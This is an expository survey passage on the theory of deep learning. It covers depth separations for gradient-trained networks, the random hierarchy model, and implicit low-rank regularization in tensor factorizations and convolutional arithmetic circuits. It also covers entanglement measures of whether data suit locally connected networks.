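Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found the first case where gradient descent provably learns a function that needs depth. The function outputs 1 within a certain distance of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The weaker network has one hidden layer and a linear output. The stronger one also clips its output to between 0 and 1. Gradient descent trains only the stronger network's output weights and leaves its random hidden layer fixed. Safran and Lee proved that this training reaches any desired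 accuracy with a polynomial number of units, examples and steps.

For one heavy-tailed distribution of inputs in d dimensions, any algorithm that returns the weaker network either takes exponential time or has a squared error of at least about 1/d⁴. For a second distribution, whose inputs all lie within distance 2 of the origin, the time ordinary gradient descent needs to reach error ε grows exponentially with the smaller of d and 1/√ε, up to logarithmic factors. If ε is fixed, this bound is only polynomial in d, so the separation is strong only at high accuracy. The guarantee for the stronger network is also far from practical because it requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, though Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

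Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained much smaller numbers for targets of the form g(xᵀAx), where a function g of one variable is applied to a quadratic function of the input. Their training procedure fixes the first layer at random, takes one gradient step on the second layer and then trains the output layer. The gradient step makes the second layer compute a smoothed version of the target. Smoothing shrinks the target's degree-k part by a factor of about d^(−k), so the quadratic part dominates and the network obtains xᵀAx almost directly, which leaves only g for the output layer to fit.

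This takes about d⁴ examples, or d² if the first activation has no constant or linear part. Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need about d^(2p) if g is a polynomial of degree p. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10¹² examples for d = 100 and p = 3, compared with 10⁸ or 10⁴.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that two-layer networks cannot learn one of these targets efficiently. The target is a constant plus a term that is zero when less than half of the input's squared length lies in a certain subspace of d/2 dimensions, and otherwise grows with the excess. The three-layer network learns it from polynomially many examples, up to an error of about d^(−1/6). A two-layer network can match that error only if its width or weights grow faster than any polynomial in d. However, the exponent in this lower bound is only of order d^(1/12) log d, and d^(1/12) is about 3 when d is a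 million.

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) later quantified the benefit of learning in stages. Its target function projects a Gaussian input of dimension d onto a smaller number of directions, combines a polynomial of each projection into a single number, and applies another function to that number. In one example with √d directions, a three-layer network learns the whole target from about d^1.5 examples, which is a million when d = 10,000. A two-layer network finds the directions with the same number of examples, but can then fit only the quadratic and cubic parts of the target. It needs about d³ examples, or a trillion, for the next part. A kernel method needs d² examples, or 100 million, to do better than chance.

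Dandi and colleagues proved the result for three layers under a specially designed procedure that trains one layer at a time. The figures for two-layer networks come from a heuristic argument, which their simulations support. In the simulations, ordinary training of all layers together gave similar results. For deeper targets, they proved that a layer learns the next feature if the layers below have already learned theirs. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) studies this staged learning by replacing the gradient steps with a sequence of spectral estimators, one for each layer.

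### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues designed a task whose hierarchy resembles the tree of a deep ConvAC. In their random hierarchy model, each of n_c classes can produce m different groups of s symbols. Each of these symbols can produce m groups of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, which gives an input of d = s^L symbols. The rules are chosen at random in advance, and no group can come from two different symbols. Groups from the same symbol are synonyms. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and has to predict the class.

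A deep ConvAC can represent this task exactly if the positions within a pooling window have separate weights. With v symbols per level, mv channels in each layer are enough. Each channel multiplies the indicators of one group of symbols, and the next convolution adds the m channels whose groups are synonyms. The task's functions are therefore a special subset of those that deep ConvACs can compute.

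In the experiments, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about n_c·m^L examples, which is polynomial in d. Two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, and the number of possible inputs is exponential in d. The table compares the two quantities for s = 2 and n_c = m = v = 8.

| Levels | Input length | Examples for a deep network, n_c·m^L | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
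| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 2.8·10¹⁴ |

The evidence for deep networks is stronger than that for shallow ones. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the number of levels for the deep networks, but their main experiment with two-layer networks varied only the vocabulary and kept the inputs at four symbols, so the exponential growth with input length is an extrapolation.

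The formula n_c·m^L follows from comparing a signal with sampling noise. A class makes L choices among m options on the way down to any given group of s input symbols, so m^L sequences of choices lead to mv possible groups. Each group appears in about m^L/(mv) of these sequences, and this count varies randomly by a relative amount of about one over its square root. This variation is the signal, because it makes some groups more common in certain classes, and synonyms share the same frequencies. In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c·mv) have a given class and a given group, so the relative sampling error is one over the square root of that number. The signal exceeds the error once P is larger than n_c·m^L. At about the same number of examples, the hidden layers became insensitive to replacing groups with synonyms.

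When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that every group was equally common in all classes, deep networks failed too. Although their layers matched the hierarchy, their error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs. The smallest version of this altered task is parity. So the original task is learnable because small parts of the input correlate with the class. Random ConvACs with many patches appear to lack this correlation.

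In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from about m^L examples, up to smaller factors. They train one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single group of symbols, so its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. Synonymous groups receive nearly the same output, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The proof requires non-synonymous groups to differ enough in their class probabilities, which Ren and colleagues verified for certain random rules. It also assumes that the network's windows match the hierarchy. The exponential lower bound for shallow networks remains a conjecture.

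*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs. Training is again layer by layer, but the examples come with labels for simpler concepts that serve as hints for more complex ones. These extra labels provide the correlation with intermediate steps that, in the random hierarchy model, comes from chance variation in the rules. Earlier guarantees covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, and this result goes beyond them.

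### Connectivity and the number of examples

Another possible explanation for the success of convolutional networks is that they can learn the same function as a fully connected network from fewer examples or with less computation. A fully connected network with the same layer sizes can represent everything a convolutional network can, because it can set all its weights between distant positions to zero and repeat the others. But its greater expressive power doesn't make it better at classifying images.

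The symmetry of fully connected layers suggests how this could happen. If their initial weights are Gaussian, no direction in the input space is special, so rotating all the training images in that space rotates the function that gradient descent learns. The network therefore needs as many examples to learn a local pattern as to learn a rotated version that is spread over the whole image. The architecture of a convolutional network builds in the assumption that patterns are local.

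*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach, 2020) proves that, for a class of problems with local patterns, gradient descent efficiently trains a convolutional network, but fully connected networks of polynomial size are computationally hard to train. Malach attributes this gap to locality and examines the effect of weight sharing using locally connected networks, which have separate weights at each position.

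Proving that one network needs fewer examples than another requires an upper bound for the first and a lower bound for the second on the same task. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) criticizes an earlier comparison by Du and colleagues for not meeting this requirement. Du and colleagues proved that a constant number of examples is enough to learn a convolutional filter and that learning linear classifiers takes a number proportional to the dimension, but these bounds apply to different classes of tasks.

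Researchers disagree about how much weight sharing reduces the number of examples a network needs. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) derives upper bounds on this number for convolutional and locally connected networks. The two bounds have the same form up to logarithmic factors, whereas the bound for fully connected layers grows with the number of neurons. But two networks with the same upper bound can still need very different amounts of data. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) does show a difference in how many examples convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks need. In the random hierarchy model, by contrast, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that sharing weights does not reduce the number of examples needed to recognize synonyms in a single gradient step, because averaging over positions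 weakens the signal as much as the noise.

Weight sharing and local windows can only reduce the set of functions a ConvAC can represent, so they are drawbacks in a theory of expressive power, but they can be benefits in a theory of sample size. Depth can still matter in both theories. In the random hierarchy model, fully connected networks with more than L layers also learned the task from a number of examples polynomial in the input length, even though their design did not reflect the hierarchy.

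## What gradient descent prefers in a deep tensor factorization

Training that starts from weights near zero tends to find low-rank tensors, even if the network could represent high-rank ones and the loss doesn't penalize them. Researchers call this kind of preference in the training procedure implicit regularization. *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) gave the first theoretical analysis of it for tensors of order 3 and higher. The preference for low rank is consistent with the 2016 theorem, even though almost all weights of a deep ConvAC give the maximum rank, because exact rank counts every non-zero singular value, however small. Training can leave most singular values close to zero without making any exactly zero.

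### How a term of a CP sum grows

Razin and colleagues studied tensor completion, in which a learner is given some entries of an unknown tensor and has to fill in the rest. Each position in the tensor is an input, such as a black-and-white image with one index per pixel, and the entry at that position is its label. The learner is a CP sum, a shallow ConvAC with separate weights for each index. It has enough terms to represent any tensor, so it can produce many completions that fit the observed entries perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one it learns.

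Let σ be the size of one term **w**¹ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ **w**ᴺ, which is the product of the lengths of its N vectors. The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps. Let γ be the rate at which the loss ℒ would fall if the term became larger without changing direction:

$$\gamma=\Big\langle-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}),\;\frac{\mathbf{w}^1}{\|\mathbf{w}^1\|}\otimes\cdots\otimes\frac{\mathbf{w}^N}{\|\mathbf{w}^N\|}\Big\rangle.$$

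Under gradient flow, the squared length of every vector in the term changes at the same rate, 2γσ. The differences between the squared lengths therefore never change. If all N vectors start with the same length w, they keep equal lengths, and

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\gamma\,w^{N-1},\qquad\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\gamma\,\sigma^{2-2/N}.$$

For a matrix (N = 2), the exponent of σ is 1, so growth is exponential for constant γ, and two terms with the same γ keep the same ratio. For higher orders the exponent exceeds 1, so the ratio of the larger term to the smaller one increases. With N = 4 the exponent is 3/2, so a term 100 times as large as another grows 1,000 times as fast. A term near zero hardly changes for a long time, then grows quickly until it has fitted its part of the data and γ drops to about zero. Terms therefore tend to grow one after another, and training can fit the data before most of them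 have grown.

Razin and colleagues proved a precise version of this only for the first term. Their theorem uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, switching at a threshold below every observed entry. All vectors within a term must start with equal lengths, and one term must start sufficiently larger than the others and point in a direction that reduces the loss. If the initial weights are small enough, the learned tensor stays as close as desired to the path of a one-term factorization, either for any chosen length of time or until it reaches any chosen distance from zero. If all such paths lead to the same rank-one solution, training ends up near it.

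Simulations suggest that the pattern continues beyond the first term. In one, the target was a 10×10×10×10 tensor of rank 5, and gradient descent fitted a factorization with 1,000 terms to 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. When the initial weights were small enough, only five terms grew substantially, one after another, and their sum reconstructed the target accurately. With fewer observed entries, training produced tensors of lower rank than the target, so the preference for low rank does not always recover the target.

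### Fitting digits and clothing with one term

A preference for low rank helps only if low-rank tensors can fit real data. Razin and colleagues tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. They turned each dataset into ten tasks, one per category, labeling that category 1 and the other nine 0.

Each image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey values, so a single CP term has about 200,000 weights. With more weights than the 60,000 training images, one term could fit even random data. Razin and colleagues therefore reduced the pixels to black and white, leaving 1,568 weights per term. They fitted tensors of rank 1 to 15 to the original data and to two randomized versions, one with shuffled labels and one with noise in place of the images.

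A single term fitted the original images accurately and predicted the test images well. On both randomized versions, its error was close to 0.09. This is the variance of the labels, and a predictor that ignores the image can achieve the same error.

The experiment fixed the number of terms in advance and started all weights near 1 for numerical stability, so it tests the data rather than the preference of the training procedure. Depth also offers no advantage here, because a single term is separable under every partition of the pixels. If the term's weights are positive, the logarithm of its output is a linear function of the pixels. These two datasets may be easy, so the result is limited evidence about photographs.

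CP rank also does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so it stays the same if the pixels of every image are rearranged in the same way. Razin and colleagues therefore proposed that a rank defined along a tree might explain more about deep networks.

### Components of a deep circuit

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the growth equation to the HT decomposition, and so to deep ConvACs with separate weights at every position. The counterpart of a CP term is one channel at one pooling window. With pairwise pooling, such a component consists of three weight vectors. Two feed the channel from the window's two positions, and the third passes the channel's output on to the next layer. The component's size σ is the product of their lengths, and if the three lengths are equal at the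 start,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=3\gamma\,\sigma^{4/3}.$$

Here γ is the rate at which the loss would fall if the component grew with its direction and the rest of the circuit held fixed. The exponent depends on the number of vectors per component, so windows of four positions, which have five vectors per component, give an exponent of 8/5 instead of 4/3. As in the CP case, the equation assumes gradient flow.

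Suppose two components at the same window have vectors with starting lengths 0.1 and 0.08, and always have the same γ. Since dw/dt = γw², the reciprocal 1/w falls at rate γ for both. The reciprocals start at 10 and 12.5, so they always differ by 2.5. The table lists the components' sizes, with time measured by the total of γ so far.

| Total of γ over time | Size of larger component | Size of smaller component | Ratio |
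|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0024 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.011 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.023 | 43 |

While γ is the same for both, the smaller component cannot exceed 1/2.5³ = 0.064, however large the other becomes. Smaller initial weights strengthen the effect. If the lengths start at 0.01 and 0.008, their reciprocals differ by 25, and the smaller component is only 0.00006 when the larger one reaches 1.

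A component that starts smaller can still take off first if its γ is large enough. For example, if γ is constant but 1.5 times as large for the second component, that component's reciprocal falls from 12.5 to zero sooner than the first one's falls from 10 to zero.

To connect these sizes with rank, Razin and colleagues use the hierarchical tensor rank, a list of matrix ranks with one entry for each block of patches in the pooling tree except the whole input. Each entry is the rank of the matricization that separates the block from all other patches. For the four-patch function h, the blocks are the four single patches and the two pairs. Each single patch has rank 2, because h compares it with its neighbour. Each pair has rank 1, the left–right rank found earlier. The hierarchical tensor rank is therefore (2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1).

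For a block of two or more patches, the channels at its pooling window form a cut, so the block's rank is at most the number of non-zero components at that window. Razin and colleagues proved that if all but a few components are small, the coefficient tensor is close to a tensor of low hierarchical rank. They did not complete a proof that training minimizes hierarchical rank itself.

### Exact rank and effective rank

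Training can make a component negligible, but a component that starts with a non-zero size cannot reach zero in finite time. When γ is negative, 1/w rises at the rate −γ, and w could reach zero only if 1/w became infinite.

The same holds for the exceptional weights of the 2016 theorem. Over any fixed training time, gradient flow is a smooth and reversible map from initial to final weights, so it cannot carry a set of positive measure into a set of measure zero. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, the trained circuit therefore has the maximum rank with probability one. The exact rank can drop only in the limit of infinitely long training.

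A trained circuit can have a low effective rank e^S even when its exact rank is very high. For example, the 64-patch matching function with light pairs at weight 0.1 has an exact rank of 2³² but an effective rank of about 6.

A function with low hierarchical rank can also benefit greatly from depth for a reason unrelated to small singular values. In the matching function with equal weights, each individual patch has rank 2 and each larger block has rank 1. These are nearly the lowest values possible, yet a shallow circuit needs 4.3 billion channels to compute the function. A deep circuit trained with a bias toward low hierarchical rank can therefore still compute functions that would require an impractically large shallow circuit. Depth would stop mattering only if the bias reduced the ranks of most individual patches to about 1. Training a shallow circuit instead favors low CP rank directly.

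### Why low hierarchical rank means locality

The blocks in the pooling tree of an ordinary network are compact regions of the image. For a ConvAC, the rank of a block equals the separation rank between that region and the rest of the image, so low hierarchical rank means that regions interact only weakly with their surroundings. Patches that meet at the first pooling step can interact within their window, but patches from opposite halves of the image can interact only through the components at the top of the tree. If one of these components dominates, the score is close to a product of two functions, one for each half of the image.

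Distance here means distance in the pooling tree. In a row of 64 patches pooled in pairs, patches 32 and 33 are neighbours, but the network does not combine them until the last pooling step. A low rank between the two halves of the row therefore limits the interaction between patches 32 and 33 as much as the interaction between patches 1 and 64.

Cohen and Shashua attributed the preference for local interactions to the shape of the pooling windows, which limits the ranks a network can represent. Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), argues that part of this preference comes from training. If so, a network may fail at a task that depends on interactions between distant regions even though suitable weights exist, and changing the training objective could help without changing the architecture.

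### A penalty against locality

Razin and colleagues tested this idea with a penalty that discourages low separation rank. Suppose that the network's output is separable, h(X) = g(X_I)g′(X_J), for two distant regions I and J. Its gradient with respect to the pixels in I is then

$$\nabla_{X_I}h(X)=g'(X_J)\,\nabla g(X_I).$$

Changing region J can lengthen, shorten or reverse this gradient, but cannot turn it in any other direction. The penalty uses this property. During training, the procedure replaces the contents of J with those from another image, computes the gradient for I before and after, and adds the absolute cosine between the two gradients to the loss. Gradients of (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 and receive the full penalty, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0 and receive none. The penalty requires only gradients, whereas computing the separation rank of a large network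 would be impractical.

The tests used ResNet18 and ResNet34, standard convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers, on two tasks with yes-or-no answers:

- In IsSameClass, the input contains two small pictures, and the network has to decide whether they show the same kind of object. The distance between the pictures ranged from 0 to 160 pixels.
- In Pathfinder, the network has to decide whether a dashed path connects two marked points among distracting paths. The path lengths, on the task's own scale, went up to 9 for ResNet18 and 11 for ResNet34.

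As the distances grew, the test accuracy of the networks trained without the penalty fell to near 50 percent, the level of guessing. The networks trained with the penalty were substantially more accurate. Razin and colleagues plot these accuracies but do not list the values.

The improvement shows that the architecture itself was not the obstacle, because the same networks did better with a different training objective. It is weaker evidence that low hierarchical rank caused the original failure. The growth equation does not cover the ReLU activations, overlapping windows or skip connections in ResNets. The penalty also rewards any dependence of one region's gradient on the other, so it could help a network that had ignored distant regions for an unrelated reason. Measuring approximate separation ranks during training, with and without the penalty, would be a more direct test.

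### How small the initial weights would have to be

The theory is most precise when the initial weights approach zero, but the time they take to move away from zero then grows without limit. For a CP term with constant γ, this time is proportional to 1/w^(N−2), where N is the number of indices and w is the initial length of the vectors. With w = 0.1, this factor is 100 for four indices and 10⁶² for 64 patches. Deep circuits have the same difficulty, since each term in the score of a pairwise circuit with 64 patches is a product of 127 weights. The simulations of tensor completion used orders of 3 and 4 and an adaptive learning rate, which speeds up training where gradients are small. They do not show that the effect is strong at the initial weights a large network would need to train.

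Real training also takes steps of finite size and stops at some point. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves for matrices that, if the step size is small enough, there is a period during which the low rank is observable. It begins when gradient descent has learned the stronger components and ends when the next one appears. The main part of the time to learn a component of strength λ from initial scale α with step size η is

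$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2}.$$

For α = 0.001, a component of strength 0.1 takes about eight times as long to learn as one of strength 1, so whether the solution has low rank in this setting depends partly on when training stops.

*Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) explains that, for a broad class of functions and almost every starting point and step size η, gradient descent can converge only to points where no curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. Larger steps therefore rule out more of the sharp minima. Gradient flow has no such limit, and the flattest solution is not guaranteed to have the lowest rank.

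### Later results on the order of learning

The proofs of 2021 and 2022 describe how fast components grow, but not the whole course of training. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, worked it out for CP sums with a special kind of target,

$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i\;\mathbf{e}^{(1)}_i\otimes\cdots\otimes\mathbf{e}^{(N)}_i,$$

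where N is at least 3 and the vectors for each mode are perpendicular and of length 1. Every term of the learner could in principle grow into any of the p parts of the target. For each such pair, the random initial weights determine a time at which the term would take off if nothing else were present. Training from vanishingly small weights processes these times in order. A pair succeeds if its term has not already learned another part and no other term has already learned its part. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each part of the target.

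The take-off time of a pair is a random number divided by λᵢ, so stronger parts tend to be learned first, but not always. Suppose the learner has one term, the target has parts of strength 1.7 and 1, and the random numbers are 6 and 3. The take-off times are then about 3.5 and 3, so the term fits the weaker part and stays there, although the stronger part would have given a better fit. A tensor learner can therefore reach a low-rank solution that isn't the best approximation of that rank. In matrix factorization, by contrast, the singular values usually determine the order.

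Yarotsky and colleagues applied their theorem to addition modulo p, written as a p×p×p tensor with a 1 wherever x + y = z modulo p. With complex weights, a Fourier transform turns this tensor into p parts of equal strength, and the theorem applies exactly. With real weights, most of these parts combine into blocks of CP rank 3. The squared error of the best fit to a block is 4 with no terms, 3 with one, 1 with two and 0 with three. Two-term sums can only approach the error of 1, and their weights grow without limit as they do, as happened when two terms approximated the rank-3 tensor 𝒲.

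In a simulation with p = 5, terms that had already grown kept changing as new ones joined the same block. So even for a simple real-valued target, training does not always add one finished term at a time. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that these continued changes are typical. Their theorem also takes the initial weights to zero before the tensor becomes large, and it does not determine how small the weights must be for a given p.

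### When low rank is not the outcome, and other reasons for it

Whether training reaches low rank also depends on which entries are observed. The overview *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025) describes a finding that, in matrix completion, connected observations lead to low rank and disconnected ones to a low nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Observations are connected if one can get from any observed entry to any other by moving between observed entries that share a row or column.

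A 2×2 matrix illustrates the second case. Suppose both diagonal entries are 1 and the other two are unknown. The all-ones matrix fits the observed entries and has rank 1. But those entries share no row or column, so gradient flow on a product of two matrices fits each entry independently. From random initial weights, the result almost always has rank 2. Its nuclear norm is about 2, the lowest possible for any completion.

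Another explanation relies on the size of the weights and doesn't require small initialization. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes what happens when training continues after a classifier labels all its training data correctly. Under certain assumptions, the weights move towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin. Meeting the first-order conditions doesn't guarantee the smallest weights overall, but the result connects training with a preference for small weights.

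When each term is a product of many vectors, keeping the weights small favours using few terms. If a CP term of order 4 has size σ and its vectors have equal lengths, their squared lengths add up to 4√σ. This sum is 4 for one term of size 1, but 5.7 in total for two terms of size ½. For a matrix, the total is 2 in both cases, so the preference for a single term appears only at higher orders. The growth equation and the preference for small weights can both produce low rank, so we cannot tell which was responsible just by observing that a network has low rank.

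Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 analysis provides a theorem for networks with ReLU and max pooling. Both derivations require the output to be a sum of products of weight vectors, and a maximum does not have this form. Razin and colleagues suggested, as future work, extending the theory with the generalized tensor decompositions that Cohen and Shashua introduced for rectifier networks.

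## Measuring whether real data suit a locally connected network

A preference for local interactions, whether it comes from the pooling windows or from training, helps only if the labels depend mainly on such interactions. Cohen and Shashua relied on intuition to judge whether they do, and Levine and colleagues left open which correlations in natural data matter. In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) replaced the intuition with a measurement. They turned a labelled dataset into a tensor of the same shape as the network's coefficient tensor, and proved that the network can fit this tensor well only if the tensor has low entanglement across the blocks of the pooling tree.

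### From a labelled dataset to a tensor

Each example has N features, such as pixels or audio samples, and a label y of 1 or −1. Each feature is a vector of norm at most 1. The network is a binary tree of small tensors in which every internal edge has bond dimension R. This structure is the general HT decomposition, so the network resembles a deep ConvAC with pairwise pooling and separate weights at every position. The network's score is the inner product of its tensor 𝒲 with the tensor product of the N feature vectors, and its prediction is the sign of the score.

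Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), while keeping the norm of 𝒲 at or below 1. Under these conditions no score exceeds 1 in size, so the loss of each example is simply 1 − y · score. The average over M examples is then

$$1-\langle\mathcal{D},\mathcal{W}\rangle,\qquad \mathcal{D}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_m\;\mathbf{x}^{(1,m)}\otimes\cdots\otimes\mathbf{x}^{(N,m)}.$$

The examples affect the loss only through the data tensor 𝒟. For instance, if every feature is a black or white pixel and all images are equally common, each entry of 𝒟 is the label of one image divided by the number of images. The best network is the one whose tensor 𝒲 is closest in direction to 𝒟. Alexander and colleagues measure the mismatch by the distance between 𝒲 and 𝒟 after scaling both to norm 1. We call the smallest such distance the fitting error.

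The entanglement of the dataset for a given partition of the features is the entanglement entropy of 𝒟. If the two groups of features are independent of each other within each class, 𝒟 is a difference of two products, one per class, and the entropy is at most ln 2. An entropy above ln 2 indicates that the groups depend on each other within at least one class.

### Computing the entropy without the tensor

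With 4,096 audio samples and two values per feature vector, 𝒟 has about 10^1233 entries. An algorithm that Martyn and colleagues proposed in 2020 avoids writing them out. For a partition (I, J), let **a**_m be the tensor product of example m's vectors in I, and **b**_m the product of those in J. The matricization is

$$[\mathcal{D}]_{I,J}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_m\,\mathbf{a}_m\mathbf{b}_m^{\top}.$$

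Its singular values depend only on the labels and on the inner products among the **a**'s and among the **b**'s. These vectors are huge, but each inner product is a product of small inner products, one per feature. The algorithm therefore fills two M×M tables, diagonalizes them and combines the results into an M×M matrix with the same non-zero singular values, up to a constant factor. For 500 examples, each table has 250,000 entries.

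Suppose two examples belong to the same class and their vectors have length 1. If the inner product is ½ on both sides of the partition, the singular values have a ratio of 3 to 1 and the entropy is 0.33. If the inner products are zero, the singular values are equal and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69.

This second case causes trouble when there are many features. If each feature contributes a factor of 0.99, the inner product over 2,048 features is about 10⁻⁹, so even fairly similar examples are practically orthogonal. The entropy of M such examples is close to its maximum, ln M, whatever the data are like. In *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2021), Convy, Huggins and colleagues pointed out this saturation in the results of Martyn and colleagues.

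Alexander and colleagues encoded each audio sample x as (sin πθx, cos πθx) with θ = 0.085. This keeps the factors close to 1 (0.9996 for samples that differ by 0.1) and so delays the saturation. But it also makes the measured entropy depend on the encoding as well as the data.

### Two thresholds for the entropy

A canonical partition separates one block of the network's tree from all other features. With eight features, the blocks are the two halves, the four neighbouring pairs and the eight single features. The two halves define the same partition, so N features have 2N − 3 canonical partitions, not counting the trivial one with one side empty. The hierarchical tensor rank consists of the ranks of these blocks.

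Let S be the entropy of the population data tensor, which replaces the average over examples with an average over the whole distribution. Let D be the smaller dimension of the matricization. If the fitting error is at most ε, for ε up to ¼, then every canonical partition satisfies

$$S\;\le\;\ln R+2\varepsilon\ln D+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Conversely, the fitting error is at most ε if every canonical partition satisfies

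$$S\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8N-12}\,\ln R.$$

The first direction follows from a minimum cut. A single edge connects each block to the rest of the tree, so the network's tensor has rank at most R and entropy at most ln R. Tensors close to each other have similar singular values, and the two terms with ε bound how much their entropies can differ.

The second direction relies on discarding small singular values. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … again be the singular values' shares of the squared norm, and let a = ε²/(8N − 12). The entropy is the average of −ln p_α, weighted by the shares. If this average is at most a · ln R, Markov's inequality implies that the singular values with −ln p_α ≥ ln R have a combined share of at most a. The others each have a share above 1/R, so there are fewer than R of them. Keeping the R largest singular values therefore loses at most a fraction a of the squared norm.

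Grasedyck's 2010 construction performs this truncation for all canonical partitions. The squared errors add up to at most (2N − 3)a = ε²/4, so the resulting tensor is within ε/2 of the scaled data tensor. Its rank is at most R for every block, so a tree of width R can represent it. Scaling it back to norm 1 adds at most another ε/2 to the error.

Alexander and colleagues summarize the two directions as a necessary and sufficient condition, but the thresholds are far apart. For 64 black-and-white pixels, R = 100 and ε = 0.1, the partition into halves can have an entropy of up to 9.9 before the theorem rules out a good fit. The theorem guarantees a good fit only if every block has an entropy below 0.00009. A random tensor has an expected entropy of at least 21 between the halves, so the theorem distinguishes data with no structure from data that a tree can fit, but it leaves most of the range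 in between undecided.

No condition on entropy alone can close the gap completely. Adding a tiny multiple of a full-rank tensor to a rank-1 tensor barely changes the entropy, but no tree of limited width can approximate the sum arbitrarily well. The lower threshold must therefore go to zero with ε. This threshold can also be much too strict. A tree of width 2 represents the 64-patch matching function exactly, yet each single patch in the function's tensor has an entropy of 0.69, thousands of times the threshold. Alexander and colleagues note that if the singular values after the R-th are small, a good fit is possible with entropies of around ln R. The entropy algorithm already computes the singular values, so one could check directly whether the later ones are small.

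### A good fit and a good classifier

A large fitting error does not imply that many predictions are wrong. Suppose each image has 32 black-and-white pixels, where the first 16 are independent and the last 16 are exact copies of them, and the label depends only on the first pixel. The matricization between the halves has 65,536 equal singular values, for an entropy of 11.1. A tree of width 1,000 captures at most 1.5 percent of the squared norm, so its fitting error is large. Yet a tree of width 1 classifies every image correctly using only the first pixel.

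The discrepancy arises because the limit on the norm of 𝒲 keeps all scores small, so the loss continues to fall as scores rise, even for examples the network already classifies correctly. High entanglement therefore rules out a nearly optimal value of this loss, but not high accuracy. The data tensor includes the labels, which makes it more relevant to classification than correlations between pixels alone, but redundant pixels still raise its entropy.

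Low entanglement doesn't guarantee successful training either. The label of a parity function is a product of one sign per hidden position, so if all inputs are equally common, the data tensor has rank 1 and entropy 0 under every partition. A tree of width 1 can therefore fit it perfectly, yet gradient descent fails to learn parity functions of many inputs.

The number of examples can be another obstacle. Alexander and colleagues prove that both thresholds, with slightly different constants, also apply to the data tensor of a random sample if the sample has at least

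$$M\ge\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{\|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pop}}\|^2\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where 𝒟_pop is the population data tensor and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For N independent black-and-white pixels, each equally likely to be either colour, the squared norm of 𝒟_pop is 2^(−N), whatever the labels. With 64 pixels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 5 · 10²² examples. Strongly correlated features give a larger norm and a smaller requirement.

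### Shuffled recordings and images

To see whether the entropy predicts the accuracy of ordinary networks, Alexander and colleagues gradually scrambled the order of the features in a dataset. They used Speech Commands, which contains short recordings of single words, and trained networks to distinguish "yes" from the other words. The training set had 5,610 recordings of 4,096 samples each. They made up to 4,000 swaps between randomly chosen pairs of positions, applying the same swaps to every recording.

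The models were a convolutional network, a recurrent model called S4, and a self-attention model limited to windows of ten positions. As the number of swaps increased, the average entropy under canonical partitions rose and the accuracy of all three models fell substantially. The same pattern appeared with three convolutional networks trained to recognize airplanes in greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

These results support a trend but not the thresholds. Alexander and colleagues computed the entropies from batches of 500 recordings, so no value could exceed ln 500, or about 6.2. For a tree with R ≥ 500 channels, ln R is at least that large, so the measurements could not have ruled out a good fit.

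Shuffling changes more than the entanglement. It also destroys a regularity that makes weight sharing useful in a convolutional network, which is that the same sound can occur earlier or later in a recording. A different kind of shuffling could separate the two effects. Exchanging the two halves of any block in the tree leaves every canonical partition unchanged, so it does not affect these entropies. Ordinary networks would probably still lose accuracy after many such exchanges, and the size of that loss would indicate how much of the original decline had causes other than entanglement.

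### Rearranging the features

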